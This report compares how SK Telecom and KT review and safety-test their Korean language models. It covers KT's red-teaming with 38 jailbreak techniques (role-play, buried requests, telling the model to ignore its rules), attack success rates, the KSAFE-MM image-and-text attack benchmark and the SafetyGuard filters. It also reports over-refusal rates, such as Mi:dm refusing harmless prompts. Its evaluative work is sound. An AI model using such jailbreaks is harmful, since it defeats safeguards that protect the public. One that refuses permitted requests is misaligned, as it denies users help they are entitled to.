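SK Telecom and KT have described their review procedures without saying how many services they reviewed, changed or refused. Readers who need these figures could check the companies' annual sustainability reports, where they would usually appear, or ask the companies directly.

The numbers of AI services an operator launched, reviewed, changed and refused would show a lot about how well its review works. For example, if an operator launched 120 services in a year and reviewed 80, a third would have gone unreviewed, which is a large gap however good the procedure. If the reviewers required changes to 30 of the 80 and refused none, those changes would be evidence that the second review finds things the product teams miss. The lack of refusals would be harder to interpret, because a team that expects to fail may withdraw its proposal or fix the product first.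 If the reviewers required no changes, the review was probably a formality, though the products may have been unusually good.

For SK Telecom, the most useful figure would be how often the second reviewers raise the risk rating that the team's own answers produced. For KT, it would be how many launches were delayed and for how long. SK Telecom's dashboard probably already holds most of the data needed.

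Even good review totals could mislead if most of the reviews covered simple tools. A company could report 500 reviews of document summarisers without ever testing its most capable model, so the figures would have to list base models separately.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

SK Telecom has had one kind of outside check on its procedures, an audit for the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it received in April 2024. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, duties and records it uses to control its use of AI. According to SK Telecom, the audit covers AI policy, risk assessment and handling, impact assessment, ethics and the response to regulation, and transparency in the management process.

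Audits are useful because auditors ask for evidence, so a company can't easily pass with only a page of principles. If a company's policy requires a risk assessment before launch, the auditor will want to see the method, the completed forms and the names of those responsible. An impact assessment should show that somebody considered how a system could affect the people who use it or are subject to its decisions. If staff found a problem, there should be a record of what they did next.

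The auditor examines the organisation, so the certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. Suppose a company decides that a chatbot may give harmful answers to no more than 5% of its test prompts. Its testers measure 4%, record the result and approve the launch. An auditor can confirm that the company set a limit, ran the test and followed its own rule, and may also ask how it chose the limit. The certificate does not establish that 4% is low enough, or that the prompts included any serious request for help with a cyberattack. A company that has never considered testing for dangerous capabilities could hold the same certificate as one that has tested for them.

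The original certificate is also limited evidence because SK Telecom obtained it only three months after setting up its governance task force. 김 (2025), in *[MWC현장]SKT, 안전한 AI 위한 거버넌스 소개…협력 논의*, reported in March 2025 that the company was still building the portal, so the 2024 audit cannot have tested whether the portal works. Later audits may have tested this, since certification bodies normally return every year.

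The 2024 certificate covered AI services for customers, and in October 2026 SK Telecom extended it to the management of its internal AI agents, as 박 reports. A.X K2 may fall outside the certificate, because a large model on a public download site is neither an internal agent nor a customer service in the ordinary sense.

### A hypothetical chatbot

The example used here to compare the two procedures is a customer-service chatbot that explains phone bills and changes a customer's tariff. Each company builds it on one of its own language models. The product, the ratings and the reviewers' findings are all invented.

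At SK Telecom, a developer registering a chatbot project might answer that it will use customer data, will not work in healthcare or finance, and cannot make deepfakes. These answers might produce a medium risk rating. The business team then works through its checklist. For reliability, it might measure how often the chatbot quotes the wrong price. For diversity and inclusion, it might test whether the chatbot understands older customers or people with strong regional accents. For decision transparency, it might tell customers that they are talking to an AI and explain why the chatbot recommends one tariff over another. For ethical responsibility, it might name a person to deal with complaints.

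The team is satisfied and sends its answers to the second reviewers. A member of the Red Team pretends to be a customer's husband, says his wife asked him to check her bill, and gets the chatbot to read out the numbers she called last month. The Red Team requires a proper identity check before the chatbot opens any account. The business team adds it, the reviewers try the trick again, and the chatbot goes live. If a customer later reports a similar leak, the team records the incident and reviews the service again.

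At KT, the product team would build the chatbot on a Mi:dm model and appoint its own responsible-AI officer. The team would define the problems a customer might encounter, including the disclosure of someone else's data, and carry out the impact assessment and the safety evaluation. If the testers found the same leak and KT rated both the risk and the potential for misuse as high, KT's written rule would require it to delay the launch.

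The developers could respond by removing real customer records from the training data, training the model to refuse requests about other people's accounts, and adding an output filter that blocks phone numbers. Management would then review the remaining risks and decide whether to launch the service. If it approved the launch, KT would issue the model card, perhaps with a warning not to use the chatbot for legal disputes over a bill, and monitor the service closely during its first weeks.

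Both procedures would probably catch this leak, because they are meant to prevent such leaks. KT's has the clearer rule about delay. SK Telecom's portal may keep a better record, since everyone involved can see which problems remain open.

Neither review would give anyone a strong reason to check whether the underlying model can write working attack software. A tester might ask the chatbot to write some, see it reply that it can only discuss phone bills, and move on. That would be sensible for this product, but the tester would learn very little about the model.

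### A base model with no product attached

The three known portal questions work badly if SK Telecom publishes only a base model, the general-purpose system on which teams build their services. When the company released A.X K1 in January 2026, a developer could reasonably have answered that the model did not handle customer data, that the company was not offering it for healthcare or finance, and that a text model could not produce fake video. On those questions alone, a very large model that anyone could download would have received a lower risk rating than the billing chatbot.

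The portal may well have other questions that would raise the rating. SK Telecom could also register a base model as an "AI project" and have the Red Team examine it. But the company has consistently described the portal as a system for AI services, and the published accounts of it do not mention the A.X models.

The underlying problem is that the portal rates a project by its intended use, while a frontier safety framework starts from what the model can do. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes such frameworks as basing the safeguards for each kind of threat on test results. A developer's plans for the model would therefore not lower its rating.

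KT's procedure is better suited to reviewing a base model. The 2024 report applies the risk assessment to an "AI model or service", the model card describes a model, and GSMA's account covers every AI system. A new Mi:dm model should therefore get a review even if no product team has asked for it.

The reviewers' criteria are less certain. KT's first stage concerns problems that users may encounter, such as an insulting answer or bad advice. In a serious cyberattack, however, the user is the attacker and gets the help they wanted, while the victims are people who have never used the model. KT also considers the potential for misuse, which partly fills this gap. In the same report, KT wrote that it expected artificial general intelligence in the near future and had developed its framework with such changes in mind. Yet in describing its risk process there, KT names no severe capability, such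 as help with a biological weapon, that reviewers must test for.

A review can also come too late. SK Telecom published the technical report on A.X K1 on 7 January 2026 and says downloads reached about 8,800 within four days. Five days after that, its *“독파모 통해 대한민국 AI 역량 증명” SKT 정예팀, 이번엔 멀티모달로 확장* (2026) gave the model's score on a state benchmark that included safety among several other subjects.

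In late February SK Telecom announced a more direct test, a red-teaming event to be held in Barcelona on 3 March, eight weeks after the technical report came out. About 100 outside evaluators were to look for discriminatory answers and ways to misuse the model, and the company planned to use the results to improve it. The hosts were GSMA and Selectstar, a firm that evaluates AI. SK Telecom's *Building a More Reliable AI Ecosystem* explains that Selectstar also belongs to the core team building the company's sovereign model. One of the organisers was therefore not independent of SK Telecom, although the evaluators may have been.

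SK Telecom may have tested thoroughly itself before the release. But the outside event could only improve later versions and the company's own services, not the copies others had already downloaded.

Leaving the testing of a model to the services that use it carries a similar risk. In August 2026, when SK Telecom was bidding to run an "AI for Everyone" service, its head of AI, Yoo Kyung-sang, promised model quality evaluation, constant red teaming, live safety monitoring and guardrails (안, 2026, *SKT AI CIC장 "모두의 AI, 대화 아닌 '완료된 일'로 평가돼야"*). These measures are sensible for a service with millions of users, but by then SK Telecom had already released A.X K2, which it named as part of the technical basis for the bid.

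SK Telecom could correct much of this by adding a question to the portal about whether people outside the company will be able to download the model. A yes could automatically give the model the highest risk rating and require the Red Team to test it for severe capabilities before anyone uploads the weights. KT could apply the same rule to its downloadable models and require testing to finish before it puts a model on OpenRouter.

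## How KT tests its language models for harm

KT has published its test methods in much more detail than its rules for acting on the results. By KT's own figures, Mi:dm 2.0 Base answers most harmful requests safely, but more than a third of deliberate attacks on it succeed. The tests do not measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

The fullest account is KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), which the RAIC first posted in September 2025 and revised in March 2026.

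### Eleven categories of harm

The RAIC started from other organisations' lists of AI risks. It used a study of the policies of eight governments and sixteen companies, the standards of MLCommons (an engineering consortium of universities and companies), and OpenAI's system cards and Preparedness Framework. From these it built a list of its own:

| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Content safety | Violence; sexual content; self-harm; hate and unfairness |
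| Socio-economic | Political and religious neutrality; anthropomorphism; sensitive uses |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy; illegal or unethical acts; copyright; weaponization |

Anthropomorphism here means that an AI claims to have feelings, consciousness or human rights. "Sensitive uses" covers specialist advice that could strongly influence a user's decision.

Raters score the severity of each answer from 0 (safe) to 3 (the worst), and any score above 0 counts as unsafe. KT's headline figure is the share of answers that score 0, so a mildly unfair remark and a dangerous set of instructions lower it equally. The published tables do not break down the unsafe answers by severity.

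### Human raters and judge models

To write the harmful prompts, KT's testers choose keywords from the categories and from real cases. A language model turns these into many different requests, and the testers remove near-duplicates. Some prompts ask for something harmful directly, and others indirectly. KT calls the share of safe answers the "Not Unsafe Rate".

A second set of prompts checks for over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. For example, a model should explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The "Not Overrefuse Rate" is the share of these prompts that the model answers properly. A model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so neither rate means much without the other.

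Several people rate each answer independently, and KT checks how well they agree with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that the raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. KT runs a further evaluation if the value falls below 0.75. This is a demanding standard when most answers are safe. For example, if two raters each marked 92.4% of answers as safe, which is Mi:dm's overall result, but chose those answers at random, they would agree about 86% of the time. Real raters with the same safe rate would need to agree on about 96.5% of answers to reach 0.75. KT does not give the kappa that its raters achieved.

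In the last stage, KT's specialists compare the human ratings with the verdicts of two judge models (language models that grade answers) and review the results.

### Red teaming with 30,000 prompts

For red teaming, KT's testers left out the anthropomorphism category and wrote plain harmful prompts for the other ten. They then rewrote these prompts using 38 techniques for getting around a model's safety training. Some techniques give the model a character to play, some hide the request among irrelevant instructions, and some tell the model to ignore its rules. Three of the 38 work over several turns of conversation.

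The resulting set has about 30,000 prompts, made up of about 25,000 single messages and 5,000 conversations. About 95% of the prompts are in Korean. KT does not say how many distinct harmful requests the set contains, but the number must be much smaller because the testers reused each request with different techniques. If they put every request through all 35 single-message techniques, about 700 requests would produce the 25,000 single messages.

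A judge model scores the answers from 0 to 7. This scale runs in the opposite direction to the severity scale. A score of 0 means the answer is irrelevant, 1 is highly harmful, 2 is harmful but less specific, 3 is implicitly harmful, 4 is neutral, and 5 to 7 are refusals of increasing quality. The attack success rate is the share of answers that score 1, 2 or 3.

An irrelevant answer therefore counts as a successful defence, which can raise the score of a model that does not understand the question. Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model in KT's comparison, is weak in Korean. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* reports that it scored 33.0% on KMMLU, a test of Korean general knowledge, against 57.3% for Mi:dm 2.0 Base. Some attacks on Llama may have failed only because its answers were irrelevant.

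### Results for Mi:dm 2.0 Base

KT compared its model with Llama and two sizes of EXAONE 3.5, a model family from LG AI Research. Higher is better in every row except the attack success rate.

| Test | Mi:dm 2.0 Base (11.5B) | EXAONE 3.5 32B | EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered safely | 92.4% | 88.6% | 81.5% | 73.5% |
| Harmless prompts answered without over-refusal | 86.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
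| Attack success rate | 36.7% | 40.2% | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| LLM Trustworthiness Benchmark | 83.6% | 87.5% | 77.7% | 72.9% |
| KoBBQ (social bias) | 81.4% | 90.0% | 79.7% | 49.3% |

The Mi:dm 2.0 report gives the same results to two decimal places, which is enough to work out the likely number of prompts. The percentages fit a set of 2,200 harmful prompts, 200 for each category. On that reading, Mi:dm answered 2,034 safely and 166 unsafely. (The Mi:dm 2.0 report appears to swap the overall scores of Llama and the smaller EXAONE. The scores by domain support the version in the table above.)

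Mi:dm gave 18 unsafe answers in the content-safety domain, 47 in the legal domain and 101 in the socio-economic domain, although the socio-economic domain has one fewer category. The larger EXAONE did better on socio-economic prompts, with 86.8% safe answers compared with Mi:dm's 83.1%.

The over-refusal test seems to have used only 69 prompts. Mi:dm wrongly refused nine of them, seven in the content-safety domain, while its three rivals refused none. KT describes this as a natural trade-off for a high safety score, which is partly true, since Mi:dm also gave the fewest unsafe answers in that domain. But 69 prompts are too few to estimate precisely how often Mi:dm answers prompts it should not refuse. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 93%.

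If the dataset contains exactly 30,000 attacks, about 11,000 succeeded against Mi:dm and about 12,500 against Llama. Mi:dm had the best result of the four models, and KT calls its performance "exceptional", but a lead of five percentage points over Llama, an old 8-billion-parameter model, is modest. Llama did slightly better on socio-economic attacks, 45.2% of which succeeded against it, compared with 46.9% against Mi:dm.

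The rate also applies to a single attempt, and real attackers try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made three would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. They are not independent, because a model that refuses a request in one form is more likely to refuse it in another, but repeated attempts still raise the attacker's chance of success.

The last two rows of the table come from public Korean benchmarks. The larger EXAONE beat Mi:dm on both, which is not surprising because it has nearly three times as many parameters. On the LLM Trustworthiness Benchmark, a model chooses the best of five responses to a sensitive question. Mi:dm did best on illegal activity, scoring 95.8%, which equals 230 correct answers out of 240, one fewer than the larger EXAONE.

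KT objects that this benchmark marks one of the five responses as wrong even though that response rejects the bias or stays neutral. If it counted as safe, Mi:dm would score 97.6%. The objection is reasonable, but KT recalculates the score only for its own model, so the figure cannot be compared with the other models' scores.

KoBBQ tests whether a model relies on Korean social stereotypes. Half of its questions come with too little information to answer them, so the correct response is that the answer cannot be determined, while the other half come with text that contains the answer. On gender identity, Mi:dm was right 99.3% of the time when the information was missing but only 63.7% when it was there. The model had apparently learned to be cautious about gender even when the text gave the answer.

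### Old rivals and newer versions of Mi:dm

The comparison was already dated when KT published it. Llama 3.1 and EXAONE 3.5 both came out in 2024, and KT kept them in its March 2026 revision. LG has since released EXAONE 4.0 and 4.5 (LG AI Research, *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report*, 2026). Beating the 2024 models does not show that Mi:dm 2.0 is safer than the models a Korean customer could choose now.

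KT's own models have also changed, and KT has tested at least one newer version. In the abstract of *Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro*, KT claims that its Responsible AI evaluations of the 32-billion-parameter model "validate safety against attacks" and support its deployment. This is KT's summary of its own tests.

The older figures are a poor substitute for results on the newer models. KT trained Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro to reason in several steps, write code and use software tools, using practice conversations in about 50 fields, including telecommunications and finance. These skills give a model new ways to cause harm, and the training can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests than before. The 120-billion-parameter Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro differs even more from the model in the table.

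### Where weapons and cyberattacks appear

KT tests for frontier risks under its weaponization category, which covers cyberattacks, sabotage of infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The category also covers content that promotes owning, distributing or making firearms, so a request for help buying an illegal pistol counts towards the same score as a request for help spreading a pathogen.

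The main tables report results only by domain, averaging weaponization with privacy, copyright and illegal acts, so they do not give even that combined score. Mi:dm gave 47 unsafe answers in the whole legal domain. If the weaponization category had 200 of the 2,200 prompts, Mi:dm's score for it would be between 76.5%, if all 47 answers concerned weapons, and 100%, if none did. For red teaming, the only figure given is that 40.8% of attacks in the domain succeeded.

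KT's technical report cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example of treating catastrophic risks separately. KT put some of that framework's subjects in a general list of harmful content but did not adopt its capability levels. The list has no category for loss of human control, the third usual example of frontier risk. The closest category is anthropomorphism, which concerns what a model claims about itself, and KT left it out of the red teaming.

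The RAIC could publish a separate weaponization score with almost no extra work, since it must already have the ratings. Splitting the category to score firearms and biological weapons separately would be even better.

### Testing refusal and testing capability

A separate weaponization score would still come from a refusal test. Refusal tests are the right choice for hate speech. An insult does harm when somebody reads it, so counting insulting answers measures the harm directly.

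KT's graders do not have to check whether instructions for a cyberattack would work, although the instructions do serious damage only if they work. On the red-team scale, a detailed but useless plan can get the same score of 1 as a plan that would shut down a hospital's computers. The scores may therefore make a model that confidently invents useless plans look more dangerous than it is, and a capable model that usually refuses look safer than it is.

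In a capability test, the tester gives tasks with checkable results to a version of the model that no longer refuses. In cybersecurity, the tester can build a practice network with known flaws and record how far the model gets into it without help. In biology, experts can grade the model's advice on laboratory problems that involve harmless organisms instead of dangerous ones.

The most direct method is a controlled trial. For example, 100 people with basic laboratory training might attempt a difficult but harmless procedure, half using the model and half using only an ordinary web search. The model gives real help if 25 people succeed with it and ten without it, but adds nothing if ten succeed in each group. Such trials are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to start with cheaper tests and run a trial only if the model does well on them.

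Mi:dm 2.0 Base would probably have done badly on a test of whether it could help with weapons. In *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models*, KT reports that it scored 33.5% on the GPQA science questions, where guessing gives about 25%. KT trained the model with 1.74 × 10^23 operations, less than a five-hundredth of the AI Basic Act's threshold. KT could reasonably have tested the model briefly and published a page saying that it gave little help with weapons.

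That conclusion would need checking again for each larger model. An intermediate version of *Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro* reached 44.4% on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection from the same questions, before KT began its reasoning training. That score is well below those of the leading models, and the benchmark does not test weapons knowledge. But the scores are rising, and KT could not tell from a good refusal rate when they had risen too far.

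### The SafetyGuard filter

KT also built SafetyGuard, a two-part guardrail that supplements the model's own safeguards. Prompt Guard checks what the user types and blocks attempts to override the model's rules, while Content Guard checks what the model writes.

Content Guard comes in two versions. One labels an answer safe or unsafe across all eleven categories. The other, a much smaller model, predicts a severity from 0 to 3 for each type of harm, which lets a service for children apply stricter limits than one for adults. KT describes the smaller version as covering the content-safety domain, so a business customer could use it to set a stricter limit for violence, but apparently not for weaponization.

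To make the safe-or-unsafe version, KT started from Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety filter. KT's engineers subtracted the weights of the ordinary Llama 3.1 model from those of the filter, which left roughly the changes from safety training. They added this difference to a Llama model that had extra training in Korean. They then trained the result on answers cut off after 100 characters, 200 characters and so on, because a filter in a live chatbot has to classify an answer before the model has finished writing it.

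KT reports the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of answers flagged by the filter that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that the filter flags). A perfect score is 100.

| Filter | KT's benchmark, full answers | KT's benchmark, while the model writes | Kor Ethical QA, full answers | Kor Ethical QA, while the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGuard (final version) | 98.38 | 98.36 | 97.75 | 97.79 |
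| Llama Guard 3 | 82.05 | 85.64 | 83.29 | 86.45 |
| Kanana Safeguard (Korean filter) | 93.45 | 90.38 | 80.20 | 73.94 |

KT's benchmark contains 7,342 examples, half of them harmful. If the SafetyGuard filter's mistakes were split evenly between harmful and safe answers, it would miss about 60 of the 3,671 harmful ones and wrongly block about 60 safe ones. The filter is almost as accurate on unfinished answers.

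Some of the lead may arise because KT wrote this benchmark around the same categories it used to train the filter. Kor Ethical QA is public and has 29,146 examples, so the high score there is better evidence. KT does not break down either score by category, and it gives no comparable figures for Prompt Guard, the part meant to stop the attacks that got past Mi:dm so often. KT also tested the model and the filter separately, so the results do not show how many of the roughly 11,000 successful attacks SafetyGuard would have blocked.

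KT has released the safe-or-unsafe filter as open source. Outsiders can check its performance for themselves, though attackers can also practise against it.

### KSAFE-MM: attacks that combine pictures and text

KT's technical report lists its focus on text as a limitation. In May 2026, *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An et al., 2026) presented a safety benchmark for models that read both images and Korean text. The team came from Korea University and KT, whose joint research centre provided half the funding. All five KT members had worked on the RAIC's technical report, so at least some of KT's testers were still doing this work in the spring of 2026.

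KSAFE-MM uses the RAIC's eleven categories and has 14,135 test items in two parts. The first part has 1,650 items that adapt an existing English benchmark to Korea. For the second, the researchers drew 533 sensitive topics, such as rental fraud and the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islands, from 98 social issues and posts on a Korean web forum. They made 1,135 image-question pairs, then had Mi:dm 2.0 Base write ten attack versions of each question. KT distributes the dataset only to verified researchers through its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

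The researchers tested 12 models, none of them from KT. One was A.X-4.0-VL-Light, a small image-reading model from SK Telecom, which had the highest attack success rate on the first part, 61.6%. On the second part, its attack success rate was 43.0% and it refused only 2.0% of requests. HyperCLOVA X THINK, from the Korean company Naver, was at the other extreme, with an attack success rate of 10.4% and a refusal rate of 51.0%. Kim and colleagues found that models with high refusal rates also tended to refuse safe requests in a separate test.

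The wording of an attack affected its success much more than the Korean setting did. Adding real Korean references to a set of translated questions raised the attack success rate for one model from 37.4% to 40.1%. Presenting the request as a programming task raised the rate for Google's Gemma 27B to 74.2%, from 13.4% with plain questions.

The KSAFE-MM paper scores weaponization separately, which KT's technical report does not. On the second part of the benchmark, 11 of the 12 models did worst on weaponization. A.X-4.0-VL-Light gave harmful answers to 78.9% of these prompts, or about 800 of 1,012. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave no harmful answers on the first part but answered 23.5% of prompts harmfully on the second.

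These figures are worrying, but they still measure refusal, and this category is also broad. One sample topic is spreading fear that North Korea's rubbish-carrying balloons might hold biological agents. A model that writes such a rumour does something harmful without showing any knowledge of biology.

The percentages also depend on how the answers are graded. The researchers used two judge models and counted an answer as harmful if either one flagged it. The average attack success rate on the second part was 30.9% under that rule, but would be 13.8% if both judges had to flag an answer. The most and least vulnerable models were the same either way, so the ranking at the extremes is more reliable than the rates. In a check of 300 answers, the automatic verdict matched human raters 81.3% of the time. KT's text red teaming also relies on a judge model, and a similar error rate there could easily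 outweigh Mi:dm's five-point lead over Llama.

### Whether a score can stop a release

None of these documents gives a score that a model must reach before KT releases it. KT does use two thresholds for other purposes. A kappa below 0.75 leads to a further evaluation, and SafetyGuard blocks an answer whose severity is above the limit chosen for the service.

The RAIC has turned the tests into an internal tool that developers can run through a web page while they build a model, so the scores are probably part of the safety evaluation that each product undergoes before launch. KT's managers may see the scores before they decide whether to launch a product, and may have an unwritten idea of which scores are acceptable. Bae told GSMA that KT still needed "proof of effectiveness, not just frameworks", and had to show that its safeguards work across different scenarios over time.

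The smallest Mi:dm 2.0 model gives a rough idea of how much risk KT has been willing to accept. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* reports an attack success rate of 52.5% for Mi:dm 2.0 Mini, which KT lets anyone download and use commercially. If KT had this result before the release in July 2025, any limit it applied must have been higher than 52.5%. That may be defensible for a model with 2.3 billion parameters, which most people could do little damage with. It would be much harder to defend for Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro, and KT has not said whether the same limit, or any limit, applies to both.

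## What SK Telecom has published about the safety of A.X K1

SK Telecom's technical report on A.X K1 contains no safety results. It gives 23 scores for the model's reasoning mode, none from a test with harmful requests, so it has no figure to compare with KT's published attack success rates. The report also describes no safety training, although SK Telecom disclosed seven months later that the model had received some.

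### A large model on a short deadline

The government's sovereign AI project funded A.X K1 and gave SK Telecom about four months to build it. According to *A.X K1 Technical Report*, pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from raw text) took about 73 days. That left roughly seven weeks for everything else, including design, fine-tuning and any tests of the finished model.

SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on about 10 trillion tokens. It started with about 7 trillion tokens of general text, then used 1.66 trillion tokens of harder material to improve the model's reasoning and 600 billion tokens to train it to handle long documents.

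When SK Telecom (2025) announced A.X K1 in December 2025, it called the model South Korea's first "teacher model" for smaller and specialised applications. A teacher model produces examples or answers from which smaller models learn. An SK Telecom official told Digital Today that the company wanted A.X K1 to serve as a kind of national infrastructure, with small specialised models built on its knowledge.

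This makes it more important to review the base model. If A.X K1 has a dangerous capability or undesirable behavior, the smaller models may inherit it, and a team reviewing one of them as a translation tool or document assistant is unlikely to check for it.

### How much computing A.X K1 took

SK Telecom chose the size of A.X K1 by working out how much computing it could afford. It planned to run 1,024 NVIDIA H200 chips for 75 days and expected each chip to perform 3.84 × 10^14 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the budget was

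1,024 × 75 × 86,400 × (3.84 × 10^14) ≈ 2.55 × 10^24 operations.

The AI Basic Act's threshold for its duties on very large models, 10^26 operations, is about 39 times higher.

The chips were slower than SK Telecom had assumed in its budget. In a test on 64 machines, its engineers first measured about 0.95 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. Changing how the chips shared the work, along with other improvements, raised this to 3.02 × 10^14, still about a fifth below the plan. SK Telecom made up the difference by expanding to 1,536 chips several days into the training.

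Two other estimates help to check the budget. One is based on the larger number of chips all running at the best measured speed for the full 73 days, so it is probably too high. The other applies the six-operations rule of thumb to 33 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

| Estimate | Operations | How many times higher the threshold is |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom's planned budget | 2.55 × 10^24 | 39 |
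| 1,536 chips for 73 days at the best measured speed | 2.92 × 10^24 | 34 |
| Rule of thumb from parameters and tokens | 1.98 × 10^24 | 51 |

Fine-tuning would hardly change these figures. SK Telecom reports using about 60.6 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) of A.X K2, less than 1% of the pre-training text. A.X K1 is therefore well below the threshold on every estimate.

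### What the January report covers

SK Telecom tested A.X K1 on mathematics, code, knowledge, Korean, instruction following, long context and agent tasks, but not on safety. The only agent test, τ²-Bench Telecom, measures how well a model handles customer service for a telecom company. This is a sensible test for SK Telecom to run, but it provides little evidence of what the model could do with hacking tools.

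SK Telecom's account of how it trained the model to answer users also does not mention safety. The company sorts the roughly 7.5 million fine-tuning examples into mathematics, code, science and knowledge, instruction following, tool use and general conversation. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model received rewards for correct answers and lost them for misusing the markers around its reasoning. All the prompts for this stage came from instruction following.

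The report ends with three limitations: SK Telecom could not spread the model's work across as many chips as it wanted, it had less computing power than its competitors, and the model could read only text. These matter to engineers who want to build a better model, but a customer deciding whether to offer A.X K1 to the public would need different information, such as how easily users could get around its refusals.

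In an early version of the model's download page, *A.X K1*, SK Telecom promised evaluation results for 4 January 2026 and warned that the model might produce incorrect or misleading information. The warning is useful, but it does not cover the harm a model can cause with correct information.

### Safety training that came to light later

In August 2026, SK Telecom wrote in *A.X K2 Technical Report* that A.X K1 had "already benefited" from a set of safety training examples. The January report left them out, possibly because the company counted them as general conversation or added them in a later round of training. The omission shows why a lack of published evidence of safety work should not be counted as evidence that none was done.

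The examples came from a method called Evolved Safety Specification Alignment. *ESSA*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, presents it as a remedy for models' tendency to refuse harmless requests and to give in to attackers who build up a misleading context over several turns of conversation.

The method starts with a short constitution, a set of principles in three levels that determines which rules take priority. A language model then drafts safety rules for each combination of subject area and type of task, and improves them over many rounds. Judges compare the drafts from several perspectives and remove repetition. Next, a model writes example answers under these rules, with the reasoning behind them, and the developers fine-tune their own model on the examples.

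This could help because the right answer often depends on the task, and a request to summarise a news report about a poisoning may use most of the same words as a request to plan a poisoning. According to the paper's abstract, the method improved several safety measures and had mixed but modest effects on general ability. These results support the method, but they don't come from testing A.X K1.

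SK Telecom extended the method for A.X K2. It used 50 sets of rules, one for each combination of five subject areas and ten types of task, and wrote new examples in English and Korean. It then removed examples that still contained unsafe material or excessive refusals. About 83,000 of the 9.05 million fine-tuning examples (0.9%) concern safety. This small share does not show how well the training worked, because a few good examples can change a model's behaviour more than many poor ones.

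SK Telecom also added safety training to the later stages of reinforcement learning. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and the training favoured the highest-scoring answers. For red-team prompts, a language model scored the answers on nine dimensions, including insults, adult content, illegal activity, hate and bias, as well as how informative and comprehensible the answer was. The reward was based on an overall harmfulness rating. SK Telecom aimed to train the model to give a safe answer where one exists, rather than just refuse.

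This is a good way to handle a question about mixing household cleaners, where a refusal might leave someone in danger. It is less reassuring for a question about growing a pathogen, because a language-model judge may fail to identify which laboratory details would help an attacker and so could reward an answer that sounds careful but reveals the difficult step.

Between stages, the developers looked for the model's weakest behaviours and wrote new training data to correct them. They presumably had at least a rough measure of safety to guide this work. SK Telecom could publish the model's scores on that measure before and after safety training, which would be much better evidence than a description of the training. The benchmark results on the A.X K2 model card do not include safety scores.

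### Privacy filters and dangerous knowledge

SK Telecom explains more clearly how it protects personal information. The data process for A.X K1 included anonymisation. For A.X K2, the company says it searches the text it collects itself for identifiers, mainly email addresses and numbers such as phone numbers, and replaces them with labels. It has separate detection rules for each type of identifier and reviews them for mistakes.

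The protection has a large gap, though, because SK Telecom does not repeat the process on public datasets and relies on their publishers to have done it. A.X K2 was trained on about 3.9 trillion tokens of English web text, mostly from public datasets, and 1.18 trillion tokens of Korean web text that SK Telecom collected. Most of the web text therefore did not pass through the company's own filter. The choice is defensible, since the Korean text is more likely to contain details about SK Telecom's customers.

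A developer can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, such as papers that explain how to make a virus spread more easily. The A.X K1 report does not describe this step. SK Telecom's filters select well-written, educational text, and the company gave extra weight to science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a detailed virology paper would probably score well.

Removing such papers would have been demanding for a team with four months, and it might also have made the model worse at ordinary biology. Still, SK Telecom has a list of identifiers to keep from reaching the model but has not published a comparable list of dangerous skills, which is consistent with its decision to give AI governance to its privacy officer.

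### What SK Telecom tells users of A.X K2

The A.X K2 model card is more open about the model's limitations than the A.X K1 report. SK Telecom warns that safety training reduces but does not eliminate unsafe answers, and that hostile prompts may still produce harmful content. The company admits that it ran no dedicated numerical test of bias. It notes that most of the benchmarks involve a single question and answer, although the model is meant for tasks with many steps.

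The card advises against relying mainly on the model for medical, financial, employment, legal or safety-critical decisions. SK Telecom also asks users not to produce unlawful content, spread targeted disinformation, impersonate people or get around the model's safety behaviour to cause harm. The list does not explicitly mention weapons or cyberattacks, though the ban on unlawful content would cover much of what an attacker might want.

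SK Telecom words these limits as a request. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use and modify the model without accepting a list of forbidden purposes, so the limits mainly help honest users who want to know what uses the developer intended. The model card advises companies that build products on A.X K2 to supply their own safeguards and keep a person involved in important decisions. Users can email reports of harmful answers or suspected misuse to the same address that handles questions about licences and deployment.

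The next models in the A.X family will need different tests. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 ALM* introduces an audio model that holds spoken conversations and waits when a speaker hesitates. The company plans to release this model's weights too. A fraudster could use a natural-sounding voice to pretend to be a bank employee, and a test using only written prompts would not show how well the model could do this.

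### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers have evaluated A.X K1 at least once, at the red-teaming event in Barcelona in March 2026. A panel was to turn their findings into scores, but Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom to Put Korea's Flagship AI to the Test at MWC* (2026) reported beforehand that the organisers would not disclose the scores, the ranking or the number of companies taking part.

Keeping the results secret may have made companies more willing to enter, and SK Telecom could still learn from them. But the public can tell only that the company agreed to be tested, not how well its model did. SK Telecom could release its own score, or at least describe the worst problem the evaluators found and what it did about it.

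A.X K1 also passed the first government evaluation of the sovereign AI project, but safety was only one of several subjects in the evaluation's benchmark. The government's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024 to study and test advanced AI, would be a better source on the model's safety. If the institute published a test of A.X K1 that included cyberattacks or biology, outsiders would learn more from it than from anything in the technical report.

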